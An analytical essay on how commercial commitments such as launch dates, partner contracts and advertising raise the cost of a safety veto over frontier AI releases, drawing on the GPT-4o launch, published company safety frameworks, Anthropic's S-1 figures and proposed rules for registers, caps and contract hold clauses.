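# Launch dates, partner contracts and the price of an AI safety veto: how to keep review ahead of commercial commitments

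## What a safety veto is and how commitments raise its price

A safety veto is the formal power to stop or delay the training or release of an AI model on safety grounds. The veto body is the committee, board or officer that holds this power, and the sign-off is its recorded decision that a model can be released. Developers of the largest AI models began setting up veto bodies around 2023, usually alongside a written policy on which dangers to test for.

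Long before a sign-off, other parts of the company prepare for launch by announcing dates, signing customers and booking advertising. Each of these is a commitment, meaning any act before launch that makes a later delay more costly. The price of a veto on a given day is everything the company would lose by blocking or delaying the launch that it would not lose by launching. Commitments raise that price without changing the veto body's legal power. By the time the body meets, a veto may therefore cost more than anyone present is willing to accept, even though the body still has full authority to issue one.

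### The GPT-4o launch

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and speech, in a live webcast on 13 May 2024. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In the framework's first version, the company assigned the testing to a Preparedness team, which reported to a Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that advises OpenAI's leaders.

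The Washington Post published an account of the launch that July, which the Sun Journal reprinted. According to three people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's leaders had set a May date, and members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet it. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a party to celebrate the product. One of the three complained that leaders had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Testers then squeezed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from staff. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

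In October, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gave a second account, reporting that testing took nine days, with staff working more than 20 hours a day. One source described safety teams pleading with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches at the safety teams' request, over the objections of the commercial side, but this time she told them the date could not move. The sources said this was because OpenAI wanted to draw attention before Google opened its I/O developer conference on 14 May. By this account, testing was not entirely finished or verified by launch day, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

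OpenAI disputed much of this. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She pointed to extensive internal and external tests and to some multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for further safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that the voice function had been delayed until the autumn for this reason. The company also denied that Google's calendar had affected the launch date, and told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

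A representative of the Preparedness team gave the most detailed defence. He told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. He still thought it was a poor way to work, and Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

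According to one of Fortune's sources, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated the model a "medium" risk and had promised not to release any model rated "high". The company attributed the higher scores to a flaw in the later tests and stood by its rating. Whoever was right, acting on the finding by then would have meant withdrawing a product already in use, rather than postponing a webcast, as it would have two weeks earlier.

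All the damaging details come from people whom neither outlet named. The Post's sources feared retaliation, and Fortune's feared breaching nondisclosure clauses. Both fears are believable, but a reader cannot tell what each person saw at first hand or whether the outlets shared some sources. If they did, the second account confirms less than it appears to. The plea to Murati and the persuasion finding seem to rest on a single source each. The best defence of the tests is also anonymous. Critics and defenders agree that the tests took about a week, the date was tight, and the company did not want to repeat the experience, so these points are the most reliable. They disagree about whether the tests were complete, and public evidence does not settle that.

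People who spoke under their own names described a pattern but gave no evidence about the GPT-4o launch. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, before that launch, spoke of safety work rushed to meet shipping dates. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, argued in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic that sprinting from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to the summary in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

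The party hardly committed OpenAI to anything, since a company can cancel a party and lose only the price of the catering, but it is evidence of what leaders expected the tests to find. The webcast was the real commitment, because moving it would have let Google dominate that week's news. The fallback plan, which got less attention than it deserved, was to have a tested version ready. OpenAI could then in principle reject the new model and keep the date, so vetoing the new model would have been much less disruptive than vetoing the launch.

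### Moving first

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), mostly with nuclear powers in mind. His central observation is that a party can gain by giving up its own options, as long as the other side sees it do so. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who had hoped to scare it off must now either fight or leave it alone. The enemy now has the last chance to avoid a battle, and can do so only by backing down.

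A commercial commitment made before a safety review works like a fait accompli. One party acts before the other has decided anything, and the other must then accept the result or take on the burden of undoing it. Suppose a veto body must decide whether a model should be released on 13 May. If nobody has announced the date, the body compares a launch in May with a launch in June. Once the company has invited the press, the body is comparing a launch in May with a public cancellation, even though the model and the test results may be identical.

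Let *H* be the harm that the veto body expects a delay to prevent, and *P* the price of the veto in the same units. A body that weighs the two will block a release when *H* is greater than *P*. If commitments raise the price from *P*₀ to *P*₁, the body will approve every model with *H* between *P*₀ and *P*₁, all of which it would have blocked before. To take invented figures, a body that expects a delay to prevent $30 million of harm will block the release when delay costs $5 million and approve it when delay costs $80 million. Commitments therefore affect the cases that make up most of the work of safety review, which fall between models that are plainly safe and models so dangerous that the body would block them at any price.

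Schelling also had an explanation for why nobody stops this early. In *Arms and Influence* he describes a child who is told to keep out of the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step is different enough from the last to justify a quarrel. Launch commitments build up in the same way. A company puts down a deposit on a venue, briefs a few journalists and runs a trial with a favoured customer, and a safety officer who objected to any one of these steps would look unreasonable.

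The analogy is imperfect, because Schelling's parties mostly commit on purpose and make sure the opponent notices, while a company's commitments can constrain its safety team without either. An events team books early because good venues fill up, and a sales team signs contracts in March because its targets are due then. By the employees' account of GPT-4o, leaders picked the date to upstage Google. Nobody has suggested that they picked it to pressure the safety team, but it had the same effect on the team as if they had.

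Presenting a veto body with a fait accompli is different from overruling it. When a veto is overruled, the body refuses, somebody with higher authority releases the model anyway, and that person has to answer for it. There may be a record, a resignation or a leak. When commitments have raised the price of a veto far enough, the veto body itself approves the release. The file then contains a proper sign-off and nobody has broken a rule or misused any power, so an investigator who looks only for overruled vetoes will find none.

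### Who can block a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the CEO or a person the CEO designates makes every go/no-go decision on deployment and accepts whatever risk remains after safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints for one-year terms, only makes recommendations. Leadership can reject its advice or decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it. The board may reverse leadership's decision.

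On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework rules out deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it relies on the Preparedness Framework's appendix for who decides. That appendix may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is also disputed whether the team behind the tests still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

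The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit that controls the company, holds the stronger power. The public record does not show that it shaped the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI (2025) dates the committee's announcement to May 2024, the month of the launch, and the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September.

The committee's power took its present form in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to object. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company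 is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt. Both sets of terms bar the committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from the company's board but let him attend its meetings and see its papers. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but its explicit power to halt applies to releases. Whether it could stop a training run depends on how broadly "mitigation measures" is interpreted.

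Neither set of terms names anyone who can overturn a halt. But the committee gets its authority from the nonprofit's board, which could presumably narrow it, though OpenAI would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. The terms also require only two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, to stay off the company's board, so most of the people above the committee may also sit on the board of the company whose launch it would stop.

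Campaigners who had fought the restructuring counted the power to halt as a real gain. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nothing shows that it has ever imposed its values on the business. His complaint is about willingness, which no memorandum can supply, but a lack of past intervention doesn't prove that the control is illusory. An unused veto could equally mean that all the company's models were safe enough or that a veto was too expensive to use. OpenAI did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported, but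 the company's head of safety systems explained that decision and the report does not mention the committee.

One provision of the October terms directly addresses the price of a veto. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders. Read literally, this removes much of the price, since lost revenue is not a permitted reason to release. The rule is weaker in practice, because a director can argue that a missed launch hurts the mission by weakening OpenAI against less careful rivals or keeping a useful product from the public. It also binds only directors, and most of the people who sign contracts and book events are not directors.

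The default also matters. If a model needs the committee's approval before release, silence means delay. If it goes out unless the committee intervenes, somebody has to stop a launch already in motion, which is Schelling's last chance to avoid the collision. OpenAI's published documents lean towards the second default. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post from OpenAI, requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next, but adds only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The "effective approval right" in the California memorandum points towards the first default, but the contract that would settle the matter goes to the attorney general and does not have to be published.

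Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is charged with carrying out the policy, decide whether a Claude model's safeguards are sufficient for deployment or further training. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, but the policy gives neither a separate vote on a release. The board could reverse the decision only through its ordinary authority over its executives.

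Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels can't be generally released until an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument that the risks are acceptable. The framework gives several internal councils as examples of such a body, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, and sets out no procedure for overturning their decision. All three companies revise these policies often, so anyone judging a particular release needs the version in force on that day.

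### Four routes by which the price rises

Launch events and marketing are the most visible way that commitments make a veto harder to use. Announcing a date creates an audience that can include investors. One of Fortune's sources said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pushed its o1 model out quickly in September 2024 largely to impress backers in a funding round that might raise $7 billion. Kolter and a fellow committee member, Paul Nakasone, responded that OpenAI had evaluated the model rigorously and delivered it safely.

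Customer and partner contracts give outsiders legal rights against the developer. A firm that has built its product around a promised model will have staff, software and customers waiting for it. If the model is late or never arrives, the firm may be able to sue for breach of contract, which is more serious for the developer than the embarrassment of postponing a webcast.

Rivals' launch dates increase what a company stands to lose by using a safety veto, even if it has promised nothing. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, the company loses attention and customers each week it waits. It is then tempted to set a date of its own, as when OpenAI followed Google's Gemini 3 with GPT-5.2 within weeks in late 2025. Only the company's own date is a commitment in the sense used here.

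Shortened testing leaves the veto body with less evidence to justify a delay, without raising the cost of the delay itself. A committee can defend an expensive postponement if it has a clear bad result, but it will struggle to defend one because the testers ran out of time, even though that may be a good reason to wait. According to the employees' account of GPT-4o, three of these routes operated in sequence. Google's conference determined the date of the webcast, which determined when testing would end, and the Safety Advisory Group learned before seeing any results that it would have little time to read them.

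## Estimating what a veto would cost on each day before launch

A company's finance department can prepare two forecasts of income and spending to find the price of a veto on a given day. One assumes that the model launches on schedule, and the other assumes that it launches after the delay the veto body is considering. The price is the difference between the two. An expense that is the same in both forecasts doesn't affect the price, however large it is.

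The price of a veto changes as launch approaches, so someone also has to keep a list of commitments. Each entry needs the date the company made the commitment and an estimate of what a delay would cost. That estimate is usually far smaller than the commitment's full value. If a $200 million contract entitles the customer to a $5 million rebate for late delivery, the estimate is $5 million. If a delay only creates a risk of loss, the estimate is the loss multiplied by the chance that the delay causes it. Estimates can also shrink or fall to zero, for instance when a customer agrees to wait.

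### The decision rule

Let *K*(*t*) be the total of these entries for all commitments the company has made by day *t*. Let *c* be the daily cost of delay, which is mostly lost profit on sales, and *d* the length of the delay in days. The price of a veto on day *t* is then *c* × *d* + *K*(*t*).

The benefit side needs one change from the simpler comparison of *H* with *P*, where *H* already meant the harm that a delay could be expected to prevent. Here *H* is the full harm, and *p* is the chance that the delay averts it. The veto body should block the release when

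*p* × *H* > *c* × *d* + *K*(*t*)

Dividing both sides by *H* gives a threshold for *p*. In an invented example, the harm is $2 billion and a 42-day delay costs $10 million a day, or $420 million in total. With no commitments, the body should block the model if it sees more than a 21% chance that waiting averts the harm. Commitments that add $600 million raise the cost to $1.02 billion and the threshold to 51%. A body that puts the chance at 40% would therefore block the model before the commitments are made and approve it afterwards, on the same evidence.

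The $600 million could build up like this (again with invented figures):

| Days before launch | New commitment | *K*(*t*) | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | None | $0 | 21% |
| 90 | Venue and advertising | $20m | 22% |
| 60 | Two distribution contracts with penalties for lateness | $300m | 36% |
| 30 | Public launch date | $500m | 46% |
| 7 | Large customers begin moving their systems to the new model | $600m | 51% |

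The distribution contracts account for nearly half of the increase, and the venue for very little. If the harm would cost $2 billion, each extra $100 million in penalties raises the threshold by five percentage points. A veto body can therefore calculate, before anyone signs a contract, how much it would weaken the veto.

Commitments raise the cost of short delays by the largest factor. Suppose the testers want two more days to finish an experiment. With no commitments, the delay costs $20 million and the threshold is 1%. If the whole $600 million falls due as soon as the company misses its date, the threshold rises to 31%. The commitments multiply the cost of a two-day delay by 31, compared with about two and a half for a 42-day delay. Some penalties grow with the length of the delay, so the real difference will be less extreme, and the list should have separate entries for a few days, a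 few weeks and a few months. Even so, a public date can make a modest extension, like the one OpenAI's safety staff reportedly begged for before GPT-4o, almost as hard to get as a long postponement.

The rule compares only two options, and a third may be cheaper than either. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o, for example, would have avoided most of *K*(*t*).

### Which inputs are guesses

The chance *p* is easy to overestimate because it requires two things to be true. The model would have to cause the harm if it launched now, and the delay would have to be long enough to prevent it. If testers put the chance of harm at 30% and their chance of fixing the problem within six weeks at 70%, *p* is 21%, which only just reaches the threshold without commitments. To reach 51% with the same confidence in the fix, they would have to be 73% sure that the harm was coming. Few safety tests can support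 that much confidence, and tests squeezed into a week are the least likely to.

The calculation so far counts all of the harm, whoever suffers it. A company that counts only its own losses might bear half, because limited liability caps what shareholders can lose and many victims will never sue. Its thresholds for blocking a launch would then double, to 42% without commitments and 102% with them. Since no probability can exceed 100%, a company with these commitments would never block the launch, even if it were certain that waiting would prevent $2 billion of harm. On these figures, it would never use its veto once commitments passed $580 million.

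The law lets some veto bodies consider effects on people outside the company as well as its finances. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law therefore requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions. OpenAI's rule that its directors consider only the mission is stricter as written.

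Halving and doubling each input, starting from the case with commitments, shows which of the guesses matter most:

| Input | Starting value | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, *H* | $2bn | 102% | 25.5% |
| Daily cost, *c* | $10m | 40.5% | 72% |
| Length of delay, *d* | 42 days | 40.5% | 72% |
| Penalties, *K* | $600m | 36% | 81% |

The harm affects the threshold most and is the hardest figure to estimate. Lawyers can find the penalties in the contracts, and the finance department can at least use data to debate daily sales. Plausible estimates of the harm, however, might range from $200 million to $20 billion, which puts the threshold between 5% and 510%. The right value is the average harm over all outcomes rather than the most likely harm, because a few very bad outcomes can account for most of it. For example, a 10% chance of a $20 billion disaster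 adds $2 billion to the average.

Comparing these numbers directly is risky because people in a meeting tend to give more weight to finance's $600 million, which can be defended line by line, than to the safety team's probability, which is a judgement. It helps to calculate the threshold first and then ask the testers whether *p* lies above or below it, which is easier than estimating *p* exactly. If the answer changes within the plausible range of *H*, the sign-off should record which value of *H* the body relied on.

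The rule is a poor guide to catastrophic harms on its own, because it allows any risk if the launch is profitable enough. A developer can pair it with a fixed limit that applies however profitable the launch is, like the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and use the rule below that limit. The limit still depends on people who are willing to find that a model has crossed it, and a high *K*(*t*) gives them a reason to interpret the test results in the model's favor.

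### Sunk costs and avoidable costs

A sunk cost is money already spent that neither launching nor delaying can recover. The largest is usually the cost of training the model. The company has spent that money whether the model comes out in May, in June or never, so it is not part of *K*(*t*). Experiments have found that people still let such spending influence their decisions.

Advertising is trickier. Suppose a company has paid $30 million for advertisements in launch week and can't get a refund. That payment is sunk. If the launch slips and the company has to buy a second campaign for another $30 million, the second payment belongs on the list, because launching on time would avoid it. If the company would make do with a $10 million campaign instead, the entry is $10 million plus the profit on any sales lost because the campaign is weaker.

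Future payments can be as irrelevant to the cost of a veto as sunk ones. The company owes next month's rent whether or not it launches, so the rent appears in both forecasts. AI developers' biggest bills are of this kind.

### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in November. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic also has long contracts for compute (the chips and data centres that run its models), and it owes much of that money however little its customers use.

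In its agreement with Google, for example, Anthropic promised to spend a minimum amount between April 2026 and July 2033. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) quotes a draft prospectus seen by Reuters: "if our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". A six-week dip in usage would not reduce that minimum, but it wouldn't necessarily trigger an extra payment either, since Anthropic would have years to make up the shortfall.

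SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, rents capacity to Anthropic on looser terms. Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, expected in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). The widely reported total of $120.5 billion is a maximum, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

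At that monthly rate, about $4.3 billion would fall due during a 42-day delay, but it isn't part of the cost of a veto because Anthropic would owe it even if it launched on time. Giving notice on the first day of the delay wouldn't avoid it, since the notice period is longer than 42 days. Including the $4.3 billion by mistake would raise the threshold in the worked example from 21% to about 235%, which would imply that blocking a launch is never justified. Part of the bill would become avoidable only if the hold were much longer or Anthropic abandoned the model, and that part would then count as a saving from blocking.

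#### Which total to use

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments run from $417 billion to $900.9 billion. They differ mainly because Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, so reporters added up the contracts themselves. The Reuters figure of $518 billion came from the earlier draft and covered six partners. Kahn counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The New York Times reached $807 billion by including agreements that are still conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives the lowest figure, $417 billion, and adds that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double it.

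Anthropic's own figures now supersede all of these. It filled in the blank with $895.4 billion on 2 November, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) noted, and raised the total to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The later figure is the one to cite for purchase commitments and leases, substantially all of them for compute and infrastructure. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects it might pay under arrangements with no fixed amount. The total could also fall. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that either party can now cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a cloud provider, because Lambda failed to secure a site in time, although Anthropic has no present plan to do so.

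However, none of these totals belongs in the formula. About half of the money is due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or an average of roughly $8.1 billion every 42 days. Nearly all of that appears in both forecasts.

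#### What Anthropic would lose

A delay would cost Anthropic the margin on the sales it lost. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $184 million a day. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that in the first half of the year the company kept roughly 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At those rates, the $10 million a day in the worked example corresponds to a new model that raises sales by about 8%. A model that raised sales by 30% would earn $36 million a day, and delaying it for six weeks would cost $1.5 billion, enough to push the threshold to 77% even before Anthropic had signed any contracts.

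Nobody outside the company can say which of these is closer. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, but that figure can't be used as the uplift from a new release. Many of those customers had presumably used an older Claude model and would have kept using it if the new one had been late.

The 66 cents is also uncertain because it depends on Anthropic saving the cost of serving customers when it sells less. With fixed compute contracts, the company saves that money only if it has another use for the chips, which it probably does. Tom's Hardware quoted the filing's description of compute as a single pool shared by training, research and serving, in a business where demand exceeds supply. During a delay, the chips set aside for the new model could serve customers of the old one or run the extra safety tests. Anthropic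 also spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which Rijo reported costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. But short-term capacity is easier to stop paying for, and if some of those commitments expired during a delay and Anthropic did not renew them, the saving would reduce *c*.

A delay postpones some sales and loses others. If customers start using a model six weeks later but use it for just as long, the company loses little beyond the use of the money in the meantime. If a rival will release a better model on a fixed date, the delay shortens the new model's time in the lead by six weeks. Yeni Şafak noted that no developer has held the lead for long, so the second case is probably closer to the truth. If a model would otherwise have led for six months, a six-week delay would remove almost a quarter of that time.

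*K*(*t*) should include the loss from a customer leaving for good, multiplied by its probability. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), or around 5% each on average. At the third-quarter pace, one of them would bring in about $3.4 billion a year, of which Anthropic might keep $2.2 billion. If missing a promised date created an extra 10% chance that one of them would leave for a year, that would add about $220 million to *K*(*t*) and raise the threshold from 21% to 32%. The 10% is a guess, but it deserves more of a finance team's attention than the cost of a venue.

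Fixed payments matter to a delay only through cash, because they keep falling due while part of the income meant to cover them is missing. Rijo reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so losing another $420 million of margin would have made it about three-quarters larger. A company that had to borrow the $420 million for a year at 10% would pay $42 million in interest, an avoidable cost of the delay. A company that could not borrow might face default, which would cost far more. Anthropic is far from that point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash on hand at $131 billion before the share sale. A cash shortfall would matter much more for a developer with similar contracts and little cash, or for Anthropic in a later year if growth slowed while its contracts kept expanding.

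### What shareholders lose when a product is late

Executives who oppose a delay may also point to the share price. Economists use event studies to measure how announcements affect share prices. For each company, the researcher estimates from past trading how its shares usually move with the market, then subtracts the return this pattern predicts for the day of the announcement from the actual return. The difference, called the abnormal return, is *R* − (α + β*R*ₘ), where *R* is the return on the company's shares, *R*ₘ is the return on the market, and α and β are the estimates from past trading. A single company's shares might have moved for an unrelated reason, so the researcher averages over many announcements.

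The standard reference, Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal's *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), applied this method to about a hundred product delays announced by listed companies. Later writers usually quote its result as an average loss of about 5% of market value. Their 2008 follow-up used company accounts instead of share prices and found that delays also hurt profitability, which suggests that investors had not simply panicked. Anurag Sharma and Nelson Lacey's 2004 study of American drug companies covers a situation closer to a safety veto, because a regulator decides whether the product may be sold. Share prices fell much more when the regulator rejected a drug than they rose when it approved one, probably because investors had expected approval.

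Applying 5% directly to Anthropic gives an absurdly large loss. Observer calculated that the company was worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of its offering range, so the loss would be $51 billion. That is more than six times Anthropic's sales over 42 days at its third-quarter pace, even though only one model would be delayed and the others would stay on sale.

The percentage also includes more than the price of a veto. Investors take a delay as a sign that something is wrong with the product, so part of the fall reflects the fault, which the company would still have if it launched on time. Launching a faulty product might have cost shareholders more. The fall in the share price also already includes the sales and penalties that investors expect the company to lose, so adding it to *c* × *d* + *K*(*t*) counts the same money twice. These studies can only include companies that had led investors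 to expect a product by some date. They give no estimate for a company that delays a launch it never announced, though they suggest it would avoid much of the reaction.

A delay could matter less or more to AI developers than to the companies in these samples. AI developers release models every few months, so a delay to one should matter less than a delay to a manufacturer's main product of the year. But Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI, and investors may treat a late model as a sign that it is falling behind in general. There is hardly any direct evidence yet. Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK, and Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list. Google has been listed for much longer, but its advertising business is so large that the effect of one late model would be hard to detect in its share price.

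## Deciding who may commit the company before sign-off

Most of the people who raise the price of a veto work in sales, marketing and events and never attend a safety meeting. Each of them can add to *K*(*t*) with a signature. A commitment rule states who may make which commitments before sign-off, and up to what cost. The rule can ban commitments, cap their total cost, or allow only those that the company can get out of cheaply if the veto body blocks the release.

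### Ban, cap or conditions

A ban is the easiest rule to check, because any contract dated before the sign-off breaks it. The veto body decides with *K*(*t*) at zero, which in the worked example means a threshold of 21% instead of 51%. But some launch preparations can then start only after sign-off. If they take six weeks and the model would earn $10 million a day, the company loses $420 million. That is as much as a 42-day veto would cost, and the company loses it on every launch, including the safe ones.

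Six weeks is probably too pessimistic for a model sold over the internet. Before sign-off, the company can still write documentation and train support staff, since neither makes a later delay more costly. But a phone maker that wants to build the model into its next handset needs a promise months ahead, and a ban on commitments before sign-off would lose that customer. Taken literally, the ban would also cover a $500 deposit on a meeting room, so even the strictest rule needs a minimum amount below which it doesn't apply.

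A cap lets *K*(*t*) rise to a limit. To set it, the company picks the lowest probability at which it wants the veto body to be able to block a release, *p*\*, and rearranges the decision rule:

cap = *p*\* × *H* − *c* × *d*

If the harm is $2 billion, a 42-day delay costs $420 million and *p*\* is 30%, the cap on commitments is $180 million. With that cap, the threshold for a two-day extension is 10%, compared with 31% when commitments reach $600 million. The weakness is again the estimate of *H*. If the harm is only $1 billion, the formula gives a negative cap, because the body couldn't justify a 42-day delay at 30% even with no commitments.

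A cap also makes teams compete, because whoever signs first uses up the allowance, and it gives every team a reason to underestimate what a delay would cost. The finance department should therefore make the estimates and warn the veto body well before the total reaches the limit.

A conditional rule lets sales and marketing continue before sign-off, provided the company can cheaply postpone or cancel if the veto body says no. The events team books a venue with a refundable deposit, and the sales team signs contracts with a safety hold clause, which lets the developer delay or withhold a model without breach. This allows safe models to launch on time. However, these conditions only change what the company owes. A customer that has already retrained its staff will still be angry about a delay, and the contract doesn't bind journalists who were expecting the launch.

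Conditions work much better in contracts than in public dates, so the best rule probably combines conditional contracts, a ban on public dates without the veto body's agreement, and a cap on whatever remains. In the earlier example, two distribution contracts added $280 million to *K*(*t*) and the public date added $200 million. Removing both leaves $120 million and a threshold of 27%. This is the best case, since it assumes the conditions remove the whole cost of a late delivery.

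### Registers, countersignatures, reserves and pay

The rule needs a register, which is the list of commitments from the price calculation, except that employees enter each commitment before making it. An employee who wants to sign a contract or brief a journalist records what the company would promise, to whom, and how it could withdraw. Finance adds what a delay of two days, six weeks and six months would cost. The legal department does not release a signature, and the accounts team does not pay a deposit, until the commitment has an entry number. Spoken promises also need an entry, particularly those of senior executives, who can commit the company in conversation without needing anyone to release a payment.

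The veto body sees the running total and countersigns the launch date. By signing, it confirms that the date leaves enough time for review and keeps commitments under the cap, not that the model is safe. People who have agreed to a date may feel bound to meet it, so the body should be able to withdraw its agreement without giving reasons, and the agreement should lapse automatically if the developers deliver the model late. The signature is worthless if it comes from the person who wanted the date. At OpenAI, where the chief executive or a delegate makes the go/no-go decision, somebody else would have to countersign.

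A delay reserve is money budgeted to pay for a postponement. If a company expects one launch in five to slip by six weeks, at a cost of $540 million each time including commitments, it would set aside $108 million per launch. A delay still costs the company just as much, but the safety team can ask executives to spend money on its intended purpose instead of asking them to miss their budget. Accounting rules generally don't let a company book a loss that hasn't happened yet, so the reserve has to be an internal budget line, with matching caution in the sales forecast. Unspent money should roll over to the next launch, because paying it out as bonuses would give everyone a reason never to use the reserve.

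Pay can undermine all of these rules. An executive who gets $1 million for launching by 30 June loses it if the launch moves to July, however much harm the delay prevents. The company can instead pay for results over a full year, or set the deadline as a period after sign-off. Sales commissions are harder to get right, because paying at delivery gives the salesperson a reason to resent a delay, while paying at signature rewards reckless promises. One answer is to pay at signature, but only for contracts with a safety hold clause. Nothing similar will work for employees' shares, whose value may depend on launching before a rival. At the least, members of the veto body should have no bonus that depends on a launch.

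### What the published policies restrict

None of the main published safety policies appears to contain a full rule on who may commit the company before sign-off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, comes closest. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "reviewing major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency with this policy". The same officer approves deployment decisions, so one person sees both what the company has promised partners and the safety evidence.

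The duty is narrow, though. The policy doesn't require the review to come before signature, give the officer explicit power to refuse a contract, or set a limit on cost. It also doesn't cover launch dates or advertising. A contract that obliged Anthropic to deliver a model whatever the risk would presumably fail the review. One with a $300 million penalty for lateness might pass because Anthropic could still pay the penalty and wait, even though that kind of contract makes a veto too expensive to use.

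Anthropic also uses public commitments to counter commercial pressure. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for safety work, and the company publicly grades its own progress. The stated purpose is to create a "forcing function" for work that can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Missing a published safety goal is embarrassing, much as missing a launch date is. But the company can revise these goals, and the roadmap's readers have a weaker claim against it than a customer with a contract does.

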